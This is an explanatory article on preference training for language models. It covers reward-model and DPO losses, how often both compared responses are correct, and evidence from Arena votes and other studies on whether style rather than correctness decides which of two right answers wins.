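# Preference comparisons between two correct answers and the style signal they carry

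## How models learn from comparisons, and what "equally correct" means

Preference training is a stage of training in which a language model learns from judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A judge, either a person or another AI model, reads both responses and picks one. Many thousands of these choices shape how the finished model writes. A choice carries information about correctness when only one response is correct, but when both are, the judge can compare only the writing or the method of solution.

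Developers turned to comparisons because nobody could write a formula for a good response. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct in the way that an answer to a question about who is president can be. Comparisons best suit tasks like writing these poems, but developers also use them for mathematics, programming and factual questions, which have right and wrong answers.

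Preference training is now one part of a longer process. Developers usually train the model on example answers to instructions first. After preference training, or mixed in with it, they run reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, was trained on about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Its preference stage mostly made the model better at chat, but also improved its mathematics and coding. Developers have since devoted far more computing power to checkable problems, but they still use preferences. The last training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 combined checked answers with reward models of general preferences.

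### From a choice to a trained model

Training usually starts with a prompt and two responses, often sampled from the model in training or a close relative of it. The response a judge prefers is labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use a large set of these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model with a small extra layer that gives a prompt and response a single numerical score. The model in training then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began.

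Choices are not scores, so the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of a response winning depend on how far its score exceeds its rival's:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives A an even chance, a gap of 1 gives it about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss over all pairs:

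loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is 2 higher than the rejected one's, 0.69 when the rewards are equal, and 2.13 when the rejected response's reward is 2 higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

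Both formulas depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 1 and 3 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 103. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score therefore has no natural zero, and a high score does not by itself mean that a response is good. If a reward model adds the same amount to two responses' scores for being correct, that amount cancels in the comparison, and any remaining gap must come from something else.

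Rafailov and colleagues used the same fact to do away with the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, trains the language model on the pairs themselves, with this loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

In this formula, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before preference training, gives to the same response. The number β controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference. Each β log term acts as a score, which is positive when training has made the response more likely and negative when it has made the response less likely. The derivation also produces a term that would take a great deal of computation, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses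 and cancels. This leaves the Bradley–Terry loss again, with scores that come from the language model's own probabilities.

Neither loss takes correctness as an input. A training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. If the chosen response was right and the rejected one wrong, the model can learn this only from the texts and from the pattern of choices across many pairs.

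### Two right solutions to one problem

Take a short word problem. A school buys 12 boxes of 24 pencils and shares them equally among 9 classrooms. How many pencils does each classroom get? The terse solution reads:

> 12 × 24 = 288, and 288 ÷ 9 = 32. Each classroom gets 32 pencils.

The long solution reads:

> **Understanding the problem**
>
> The school has 12 boxes with 24 pencils in each, and 9 classrooms share them equally. We want the number of pencils for one classroom.
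>
> **Step 1: Find the total number of pencils**
>
> Multiply the number of boxes by the pencils in each box: 12 × 24 = **288 pencils**.
>
> **Step 2: Share them among the classrooms**
>
> Divide the total by the number of classrooms: 288 ÷ 9 = **32 pencils**.
>
> **Final answer**
>
> Each classroom gets **32 pencils**.

Both responses give the answer 32, and both find the total and then divide. They therefore share a method, which is how a response reaches its answer. They differ in style, which covers length, formatting, tone, wording and order. A solver could keep the terse style but change the method by first dividing 12 boxes among 9 classrooms, which gives one and a third boxes each, and then multiplying by 24 to get 32.

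Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built such variants for *RM-Bench*, a test of reward models. They started with responses from the language model GPT-4o, which by default writes at length and formats heavily. They had GPT-4o remove the formatting without changing the content, then summarise the plain text into a concise version. For mathematics, they checked the original responses against known answers. The correct mathematical solutions averaged 720 tokens (words or pieces of words) with formatting, 500 as plain text and 319 in the concise version.

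The step from 720 to 500 changes almost nothing but style. The step from 500 to 319 also changes the content, because a summary leaves out some of the explanation. The pencil solutions differ in explanation too. The long one includes the reason for multiplying, which a child learning division may need but an adult checking a sum does not. Lambert argues on similar grounds against dismissing preference training as "just style", since how a text presents information affects what a reader can take from it. A judge may therefore have a good reason to pick the long solution, even though it is not more correct.

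### How equal is "equally correct"?

Two responses to one prompt are an equally correct pair if both pass the same stated test of correctness, and a one-correct pair if exactly one passes. The classification therefore depends on the test, and tests differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest sense of "equally correct" requires only that the final answers match. A program can check this by comparing an answer with a known solution or by running code against unit tests (small automatic checks of what the code does), so large datasets mostly have to rely on it. But it also accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck. Suppose a third pupil writes that 12 × 24 = 278 and that 278 ÷ 9 = 32. Both calculations are wrong, but the errors cancel and the final answer is correct.

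Language models, including the leading ones of 2025, also sometimes reach right answers through faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested models on 32 questions that a baseline model had answered correctly only through such reasoning. The rate of such false positives was 4 in 29 for GPT-5-thinking, 8 in 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. The rates would be much lower on ordinary problems, because these questions were chosen because the baseline model had failed in this way.

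A stricter test requires both responses to reach the same answer through sound reasoning. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of very hard open-ended mathematics problems, counts a response as correct only if human graders accept every step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its individual steps right but produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. Few preference datasets include step-by-step grading because it takes expert time.

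The strictest test requires that the reasoning be sound and that a competent reader find no difference between the responses that counts as a fault in either. The terse and long pencil solutions probably pass. They would fail if the prompt had asked for a one-line reply, because the long solution would have ignored that instruction, even though its arithmetic and logic are sound.

When a judge prefers the terse solution because they noticed the cancelling errors in the other one, a check of final answers still counts both as equally correct, so the choice looks like a preference for a style or method. The weaker the test, the more of these reactions to mistakes get mixed in with real preferences about presentation.

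Some theoretical work uses the related idea of equal utility, meaning equal true quality. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, define a tie pair as two responses of equal utility. They separate the features that make up quality from spurious features, such as length or formatting, which correlate with the choices in the training data but don't make a response better. The pencil solutions are equally correct under any of the tests above, but they have equal utility only if the headings and explanations are worth nothing to the reader, or if the clarity they add exactly offsets the extra time they take to read.

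### A tie label means something else

A tie label means that the annotator judged neither response to be better. Annotation rules often call for a preference even when both answers are correct.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public set of human comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has annotators mark a response "better" when both are correct and follow instructions but it is significantly clearer or better formatted. Annotators choose the top grade, "much better", when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, and also when there are "major differences in readability and formatting". An annotator who finds the long pencil solution far easier to read can therefore give it the same grade that a correct answer would get over a badly wrong one.

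Instructions for AI judges can work the same way. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a project on reward models for robots, a judge model compares two answers to a question about a video. Under its prompt, the judge must put accuracy first. If both answers are equally accurate, it must choose based on coverage and level of detail, and it may declare a tie only if it can find no meaningful difference. It must also not let length influence its choice. More detail usually takes more words, so these last two instructions are hard to follow together.

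Other studies do not ask about correctness. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) rated which answer they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Someone who likes worked steps could honestly put the long solution at the far end of that scale while knowing that both answers are 32. Some scales have no middle option. Lambert describes an early eight-point scale that forced annotators to favor one answer. The developers then reduced each rating to a win or loss.

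An annotator can also call two wrong answers a tie because they are equally bad, and Lambert notes that every response in a comparison may be correct, or every one incorrect. Tie labels can therefore include pairs that aren't equally correct and miss some that are. Some training methods handle ties separately, and others add a margin, a constant that requires a larger reward gap. The standard loss treats a win for the long pencil solution the same way as a win for 32 over 31.

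The combined effect of such wins depends partly on whether judges agree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree, found that they often differ over how much detail a response should give and whether it should use paragraphs, lists or headings. The study treats these as differences of individual taste. If half the judges favour the terse solution and half the long one, their choices push the scores in opposite directions. If most of them consistently favour headings and worked steps, their choices push the scores in the same direction, but give no information about whether 32 is right. Does a reward learned from such pairs end up favouring a style of answer rather than a correct one?

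## How often both responses are correct

Pairs of equally correct responses can bias a reward only if the training data contain enough of them. Their number depends mainly on how often the models that write the responses answer a prompt correctly.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, and a developer draws two responses from it independently. Both are correct with probability p². Exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p), since the correct one can be either the first or the second. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)².

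| p | Both correct | Exactly one correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.0025 |

When the model answers correctly with probability p = 0.5, pairs with one correct response are twice as common as pairs with two. The two kinds are equally common at p = 2/3. At p = 0.95, pairs with two correct responses are more than nine times as common as pairs with one.

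The table assumes that all prompts are equally difficult. If difficulty varies, both responses are correct more often for the same average accuracy. Suppose a model always answers half the prompts correctly and answers the other half correctly 60% of the time, for an average accuracy of 80%. In the easy half, both responses are always correct. In the hard half, both are correct in 36% of pairs and exactly one is correct in 48%. Across all prompts, both are correct in 68% of pairs and exactly one is correct in 24%, compared with 64% and 32% in the table. In general, the share of pairs with two correct responses is the square of the average accuracy plus the variance of accuracy across prompts, which here is 0.64 + 0.04. If the model always answered the same 80% of prompts correctly and always failed on the rest, both responses would be correct in 80% of pairs, and no pair would have exactly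 one correct response.

Many comparisons set two different models against each other. If one is right 90% of the time on a prompt and the other 50%, then 45% of pairs are equally correct and 50% are one-correct. A simple relation holds in all these cases, even when the two responses tend to succeed or fail together:

share of equally correct pairs = average accuracy − ½ × share of one-correct pairs

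Average accuracy is the fraction of all responses that are correct. The relation holds because an equally correct pair contains two correct responses and a one-correct pair contains one. It is useful because studies rarely count equally correct pairs, but some report enough to estimate the two quantities on the right.

On a fixed set of prompts, the share of pairs in which both responses are correct grows as models improve. Switching to harder prompts lowers it again. If a model is right 95% of the time on one set of prompts and half the time on a harder set, the share falls from 90% to 25%.

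Users may be moving to harder prompts too. Arena is LMArena's public website, where people compare responses from two anonymous models. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, hard prompts made up 37% of new prompts in mid-2025, substantially more than in earlier data. Part of the increase may come from a change in the model that sorts prompts. In a test, the new model found 60% of the hard prompts, while the old one found 49%.

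### Ties and "both bad" votes

Arena's votes are one source of real pairs. A visitor writes a prompt, reads two responses and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.8 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% and "both bad" votes 17.0%.

LMArena later released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. The dataset records all four verdicts, but the company's description does not give their shares. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) provides the closest figures, from a pool of the English conversations and an earlier release from summer 2024. Ties made up 17% of the pooled votes and "both bad" votes 15%. A little over half of the data came from the 2025 release.

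Smaller collections differ more. *DIAL* (2026), a study of how the order of two responses biases AI judges, lists the human verdicts in a sample of Arena votes and in two other comparison sets, MT-Bench and PandaLM. MT-Bench and PandaLM have no "both bad" label, so a tie there may mean both responses were good or both were poor.

| Votes | Number | Tie | "Both bad" | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
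| Arena, 2023–24 | 1,795,852 | 18.7% | 17.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| Arena, English, 2024 and 2025 | 128,317 | 17% | 15% | Fradkin and colleagues |
| Arena, sample | 7,738 | 10.5% | 19.3% | *DIAL* |
| MT-Bench | 1,199 | 29.8% | no such label | *DIAL* |
| PandaLM | 945 | 10.9% | no such label | *DIAL* |

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether these ties are mostly pairs of correct answers. Arena-style leaderboards use rating systems like those in chess, which treat a draw as evidence that two players are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues suspected that many draws instead reflect easy questions, which both models answer well. They used 106,000 Arena battles between text models, 24,000 between search assistants and 30,000 between models that read images. Draws made up roughly 30–40% of each set.

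The first experiment went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates for draws made predictions 0.5% to 3% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Skipping updates for the same number of randomly chosen battles made almost no difference. Draws therefore carry little information about which model is stronger.

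For the second experiment, GPT-4.1 rated 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely for prompts with a difficulty of 0 and 35% more likely for prompts with a subjectivity of 0. If 35% of battles ordinarily end in a draw, a 37% increase brings that to about 48%. This is expected, because two models are more likely to both be right when a question is easy and has a definite answer.

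The evidence is limited, though, because the difficulty ratings come from one AI model and nobody checked whether the responses were correct. Draws also did not become steadily rarer as difficulty rose. Apart from the lowest ratings, the only clear difference was that the most subjective prompts produced fewer draws.

One possible reason is that the draws include "both bad" votes. Tang and colleagues describe only wins, losses and draws, but their 30–40% draw rate is close to the combined share of ties and "both bad" votes in the table. That share is 36% for the earlier Arena votes and 32% for the later ones. As prompts get harder, ties between two good answers should become rarer and "both bad" votes more common, so the combined rate could stay level.

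Ties may also depend on how closely matched two models are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that, among pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, ties were more common when neither model had much of a lead, with a median rate of 21.1% among the closest pairs. Tang and colleagues grouped individual battles by the difference in the models' ratings and found almost no such pattern. Even if closely matched models do tie more often, a close match is weak evidence that both responses are correct, since two weak models can be as closely matched as two strong ones.

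### Why a vote does not reveal correctness

A "both bad" vote depends on what the voter expects as well as the responses. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. The rise persisted when they controlled for prompt language, content and difficulty, and also appeared among easy English prompts. Individual voters became harsher over time. An answer that was good enough in 2023 could therefore earn a "both bad" vote in 2024 without being any less correct.

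The site's overall figures also suggest that "both bad" votes don't mainly count pairs of wrong answers. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average model from May 2023, yet the share of "both bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. If these votes mainly counted pairs of wrong answers, they should have become rarer as models improved, unless prompts became much harder at the same pace.

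Ties and wins are not reliable evidence of correctness, because two wrong answers can tie and a correct answer can lose on style alone.

### Checking both responses

Measuring this directly requires checking both responses in each pair. Fradkin and colleagues did this for human votes, using the model GLM 5.2 as a judge. It scored 256,634 Arena responses from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy and was told to ignore style, length and helpfulness. A 10 meant that every verifiable claim was correct and any code would run. A 6 or 7 allowed a minor error or an unsupported claim. About 69% of responses scored 7 or more, which Fradkin and colleagues call the high band, and 40% scored 10.

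They do not report how many pairs had two high scores, but their counts give a lower bound. About 109,000 battles ended in a win or a tie. In 34,603 of them, or 32%, the two responses fell in different bands (low, middle or high), so at most 32% of these pairs had exactly one high-scoring response. By the relation above, at least 69% − 16% = 53% had two. This assumes that at least 69% of the responses in these battles also scored high, which is likely because battles where voters rejected both responses are excluded.

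The share of pairs in which both responses are correct is lower and less certain if only a score of 10 counts as correct. It lies between 9% and about 38%, the share of these battles in which the two scores were identical.

Ties made up only a fifth of these battles. Even if every tie was between two high-scoring responses, most pairs of high-scoring responses must have ended with a vote for one of them. In a training set, these votes would look like any other preference. Some may reflect real differences in accuracy, such as a 10 against a 7, but when the two scores differed, the more accurate response won only 58% of the time.

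The judge's scores are uncertain. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore the responses from 1,400 battles. The two judges put a response in the same band 81% of the time, but they agreed on which of two responses was more accurate, or that neither was, in only 58% of battles. For creative prompts with nothing to verify, the judge scored whether the response was internally consistent and followed the instructions, so a high score there does not mean the response is factually correct.

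A second estimate comes from a legal dataset with reference answers. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, took 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and presented each with six sets of legal passages, three of which included the passage that supports the answer. Four language models responded to each version of each question, which gave six pairs of responses per version and 3,600 pairs in all.

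An AI judge labelled each response, and a fixed rule then compared the labels in order:

1. whether the response attempted an answer
2. whether the passages supported it
3. whether it was correct
4. whether it was complete

The first difference between the two responses decided which was preferred. If the passages did not contain the answer, the right behaviour was to decline, and only the first step counted. Under this rule, 1,220 pairs differed, and Franzone and colleagues dropped the other 2,380 (66%) as ties.

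That 66% is not the share of equally correct pairs. Two responses also tied if both declined to answer a question they could have answered, or if both made the same kind of mistake. The published counts allow a closer estimate:

- **Passages with the answer.** Of 1,800 pairs, 927 tied, or about 51%. Around 61% of responses were fully supported, correct and complete. A pair with exactly one such response could not tie, so at most 49% of pairs had exactly one. The relation then puts the share with two at 37% or more, and it cannot exceed the 51% that tied.
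- **Passages without the answer.** Of 1,800 pairs, 1,453 tied, or 81%. About 81% of responses correctly declined, and 19% of pairs differed, so roughly 71% of pairs consisted of two correct refusals.

The second figure is high, but these pairs give a judge little basis for preferring one response. The refusals in the retained pairs averaged only 11 or 12 tokens, against roughly 100 for the attempted answers paired with them. Two correct refusals may therefore differ very little in style, much less than two full legal answers can.

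The preference depended on whether the answer was correct in only 56 of the 1,220 retained pairs. In the largest group, 957 pairs, it depended on whether the response should have attempted an answer. All these preferences came from the rule, so they don't show which of two correct legal answers a person would choose.

### Datasets that leave such pairs out

Answers that a program can check would give a firmer figure. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, that comes close to providing one. They took questions from five existing tests of general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each answered a random selection of the questions, with 32 responses per prompt, and the tests' own programs marked every response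 right or wrong. This produced 81,760 marked responses to 2,555 prompts.

Thirty-two responses make 496 possible pairs, so anyone with the data could count the pairs in which both responses are correct. If 16 responses are correct, 120 pairs have two correct responses and 256 have one. If 28 are correct, the numbers are 378 and 112.

The total would still not show how common such pairs are in ordinary use, because Frick and colleagues filtered the prompts. They removed every prompt that a model always got right, where both responses in every pair would have been correct, and every prompt it always got wrong, since a reward model cannot pick out a better answer in either case. They also removed prompts with less than 10% or more than 90% correct responses, with some exceptions for tests with few answer options. Outside those exceptions, each remaining prompt has between 4 and 28 correct responses,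 so both responses are correct in at most 76% of its pairs.

For the part of the benchmark that measures accuracy, Frick and colleagues drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response. In two further legal tests, Franzone and colleagues paired the right answer to each of 117 bar exam questions and 500 housing law questions with a wrong one. These tests measure whether a reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones, but they don't measure how it ranks two right answers.

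Preference Proxy Evaluations also includes 16,038 human votes from Arena, 2,564 of them on mathematical prompts, but the responses people voted on have no correctness labels and are separate from the benchmark's checked answers. No one seems to have published a count of equally correct pairs among human comparisons where a program or an expert checked both responses.

For much preference data, it would be hard even to define a count of pairs in which both responses are correct. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three annotators sort 150 pairs, 25 from each of six preference datasets. Of the 150 prompts, 106 allowed several correct answers and 44 allowed only one. In 26 pairs, the two responses were little more than paraphrases of each other. The annotators did not check whether the responses were correct. A program that compares final answers could have checked,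 at most, the responses to the 44 prompts with a single correct answer. For the rest, a person or an AI judge would have to decide what counts as correct.

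## What decides the choice when both answers are right

A judge may pick one of two correct answers over the other for any of four reasons. Suppose the judge prefers a long solution to a terse one. The choice may be chance, if the judge saw no real difference and clicked on the response that appeared first, or would have picked the other one a day later. It may be personal taste, if this judge likes worked steps and another finds them tedious. It may reflect a preference that most judges share, such as for headings and bold type, even where these don't help anyone understand or check the answer. Or the long solution may be better, because its reasoning is sounder, its explanation clearer or its answer more complete.

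When many judges compare two correct answers, random choices largely cancel out, and so do evenly divided tastes. Differences in quality and shared preferences for a style remain, but only the shared preferences give the training data a consistent signal for a style that doesn't make answers better.

| What decides the choice | Same judge, asked again | Other judges | Does the answer serve readers better? |
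|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Often switches | Divided | No |
| Personal taste | Repeats the choice | Divided | Only readers with that taste |
| Shared liking for a style | Repeats the choice | Mostly agree | No |
| Difference in merit | Repeats the choice | Mostly agree | Yes |

Individual taste and a shared liking differ in degree. If two-thirds of judges like worked steps, answers with worked steps win on average. Asking the same judge twice can show that a choice was due to chance, and asking more judges can show that tastes are divided. Neither check can separate a shared liking from merit, because judges agree in both cases.

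### Mathematical answers that are both correct

The most direct evidence comes from Arena votes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to select 2,773 mathematical prompts with a definite answer from the release covering April to July 2025. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each judged whether the two responses to a prompt were correct, and the analysis kept the 2,143 prompts on which the two models agreed.

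Both responses were correct in 67% of the pairs. Voters picked a winner in 56% of those pairs, compared with 72.5% across the whole release, so they were less inclined to choose when both answers were right. In another 23% of the pairs, exactly one response was correct, and voters chose it as the winner 74% of the time.

These percentages imply that equally correct pairs supplied most of the wins. About 804 of the roughly 1,436 such pairs (56%) produced a winner. There were only about 707 other pairs, so even if all of them had produced a winner, equally correct pairs would account for 53% of all wins. A developer who discarded the ties and trained on the rest would train mostly on choices that correctness did not decide.

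The exact share of equally correct pairs is uncertain. AI models checked the responses, and they probably disagreed most on hard problems, where both responses are less often right. Leaving those problems out would make equally correct pairs look more common than they are.

Jung and colleagues suspected that the style of explanation decided these votes. They had GPT-5.2 draw up six traits: conciseness, elaboration, rich structure, step-by-step derivation, careful handling of assumptions, and engagement with the user. GPT-5.2 then compared the two responses in each pair and tagged each with the traits it had. They measured how alike two responses were with Jaccard similarity, the number of traits both responses have divided by the number that at least one has. Pairs in which both responses were equally correct but one was preferred had an average similarity of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for responses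 paired at random.

They read the low figure as a sign that one response stood out by its style. A better comparison would be with equally correct pairs that ended in a tie. If those also averaged about 0.3, a difference in style would not explain why voters picked a winner in one case and not in the other.

Half of the winning responses were concise, 48% were elaborate and 39% had a rich structure. Without the same percentages for the losing responses, we cannot tell which traits help a response win. Still, winners were about as likely to be concise as elaborate, and these traits are nearly opposites. That fits differing tastes, or prompts that need different amounts of explanation, better than a general preference for long answers.

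### Correct proofs and working programs

An Arena vote records one person's choice, so it cannot show whether others would agree. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues measured agreement while building ProofRank (*Not All Proofs Are Equal*, 2026). This benchmark compares two proofs only if both reach the right answer and justify it completely. Three of the researchers and an outside annotator with olympiad-level experience compared pairs of solutions on five qualities. Two people judged each of 62 pairs. Agreement on a pair counted as 100% if both gave the same verdict, 50% if only one had a preference, and 0% if they preferred different solutions.

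| Quality | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Insight | 85.1% |
| Computational ease (little heavy calculation) | 84.8% |
| Elegance | 83.0% |
| Cognitive simplicity (easy to follow) | 80.7% |
| Conciseness | 58.2% |

Correct proofs evidently differ in ways that several people can see, so choices between them need not be arbitrary. Computational ease, for example, depends partly on method. A geometry proof by coordinates takes more calculation than one that finds the right auxiliary line. But two annotators could agree on how the proofs differ, such as which is simpler, and still prefer different ones. Petrov and colleagues point out that heavy calculation makes a proof harder to read but often more rigorous, and that an expert may want a compressed argument where a student needs the missing steps.

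The low agreement on conciseness is surprising because length seems the easiest quality to judge. The annotators explained that solutions were often wordy in different places, and their verdicts depended on which redundant passage they noticed. Word count matched their verdicts only 42% of the time, so someone who asks for a concise proof may not want the shorter of two.

For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built 2,944 pairs of Python solutions in which both programs were meant to work. The programs in each pair differed mainly in the amount of commenting, the division into functions, readability, or computational complexity (how running time and memory use grow with input size). The researchers hired 73 people with a background in software engineering and had three of them rate each pair on a scale from 0 (strongly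 prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no middle option.

Two experts rating the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, while two people choosing among the six ratings at random would differ by 1.94. The experts agreed most on readability, where they differed by 1.49 points. They differed by 1.93 on commenting, so knowing one expert's rating was almost no help in predicting another's. The random figure assumes that people use all six ratings equally often, and it would be lower if they favoured the middle of the scale. Even so, these ratings show little sign of a preference that most experts share. It is unclear whether the experts differed because of taste or chance, since telling the two apart would require repeated ratings by the same expert.

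Computational complexity differs from the other three because a faster algorithm has real merit when inputs are large. The experts still differed by 1.67 points. Some considered the worst case and others considered typical inputs, which suggests that people can disagree about merit simply because they imagine different uses.

Another group of studies examines AI judges that favour answers from their own model. On tasks with checkable answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, mostly because those answers were more often right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) similarly separates recognised merit from "unearned credit", where a judge prefers its own inferior answer. Correctness explains much of the self-preference on checkable tasks, but when both answers are right, style, method or the quality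 of the reasoning would have to explain the judge's choice.

### Chance and the order of display

Some votes look arbitrary. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 Arena prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The responses usually differed very little, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, more often than in the release as a whole. Jung and colleagues interpreted this as noise. It could also reflect taste, since one greeting may be warmer or shorter than another, and a single vote is not enough to distinguish taste from noise.

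People often change their preference when they judge the same pair again. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgments after three days, they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Even so, votes between similar responses are not random. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The effect was related to how alike the answers were in wording and formatting. The paper suggests that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. If those details are matters of style, they may weigh more in a pair of similar correct answers than in an ordinary pair.

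The order in which responses are shown seems to matter little to people. In about 137,000 votes on a French comparison site, described below, the first response won 49.94% of the time. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) also found no bias towards either position. These averages would hide individual preferences for one position or the other if they cancelled out, but such preferences would not bias the data as a whole.

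AI judges are much more sensitive to order. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between the two programs in each pair, then swapped the order and asked again. A judge choosing at random would pick the same program both times in half the cases. In the basic set-up, GPT-5 mini did so 63% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 35%. Qwen3-8B never did, because it always chose by position. Such choices add noise if a developer randomises the order, but they add a false preference for one kind of response if that kind usually comes first.

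AI judges may also rarely declare ties. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to judge 5,103 single-turn battles from Search Arena, where people compare models that can search the web. The prompt allowed ties and called for one when two responses cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25% of the battles, while human voters called 20.5% of them ties and a further 11.4% "both bad". Not all of these pairs were equally correct, and results may differ with other judges or prompts. But a judge that declares so few ties picks a winner in most equally correct pairs, even when people have no preference.

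Better instructions can reduce the noise. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) gives the judge a "no preference" option, because both answers may be equally correct, and shows it each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts conflict, it picks a winner at random, which removes the position bias but still leaves the result to chance. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) lets its human annotators declare ties and tells them to put correctness first, considering length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses are otherwise tied.

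### What large collections of votes can show

Most evidence about style comes from much larger sets of votes in which nobody checked the answers. The usual method dates from 2024, when Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, set out to separate the effect of style from the rest of a model's Arena rating. They added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

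Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, each d is the difference between the two responses in one style feature, and each w is that feature's weight. The regression estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes. Li and colleagues used four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. They divided the difference in length by the combined length, so responses of 500 and 520 tokens give about 0.02, while responses of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33.

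Length had by far the largest weight. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Li and colleagues stressed that the analysis was observational. A worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the weight on length would then include the explanation's effect. They concluded that the question needed randomised trials.

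In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) applied the method to Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. They dropped ties and reconstructed the text each user could see when voting. Their analysis of formatting covered 137,113 decisive votes on French conversations with 116 models. A second analysis added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, and covered the 127,092 votes that had all the measurements.

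| Feature | Change in odds of winning, formatting only | Change with length and language added |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | not included | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | not included | +16.8% |

Each figure is for a difference of one standard deviation between the two responses. For two evenly matched responses, 19% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%, and 11% higher odds raise it to about 53%. These effects are modest on a single vote, but they are in the same direction across many thousands of votes. Including every feature also moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

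The fall from 19% to 11% shows how strongly the features are correlated, since longer answers tend to contain more bold text and lists. The change of sample does not explain the fall, because the figure for bold text on the smaller set of votes was 20.4% before adding length and language. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that all these figures are associations. Length may stand for completeness, so removing its influence may remove real quality along with bias. They also found that the association for bold text was much weaker in conversations of several turns, while the association for vocabulary hardly changed. Formatting may matter less once people have read more, but users choose whether to continue a conversation, so votes from single-turn and longer conversations may differ in other ways.

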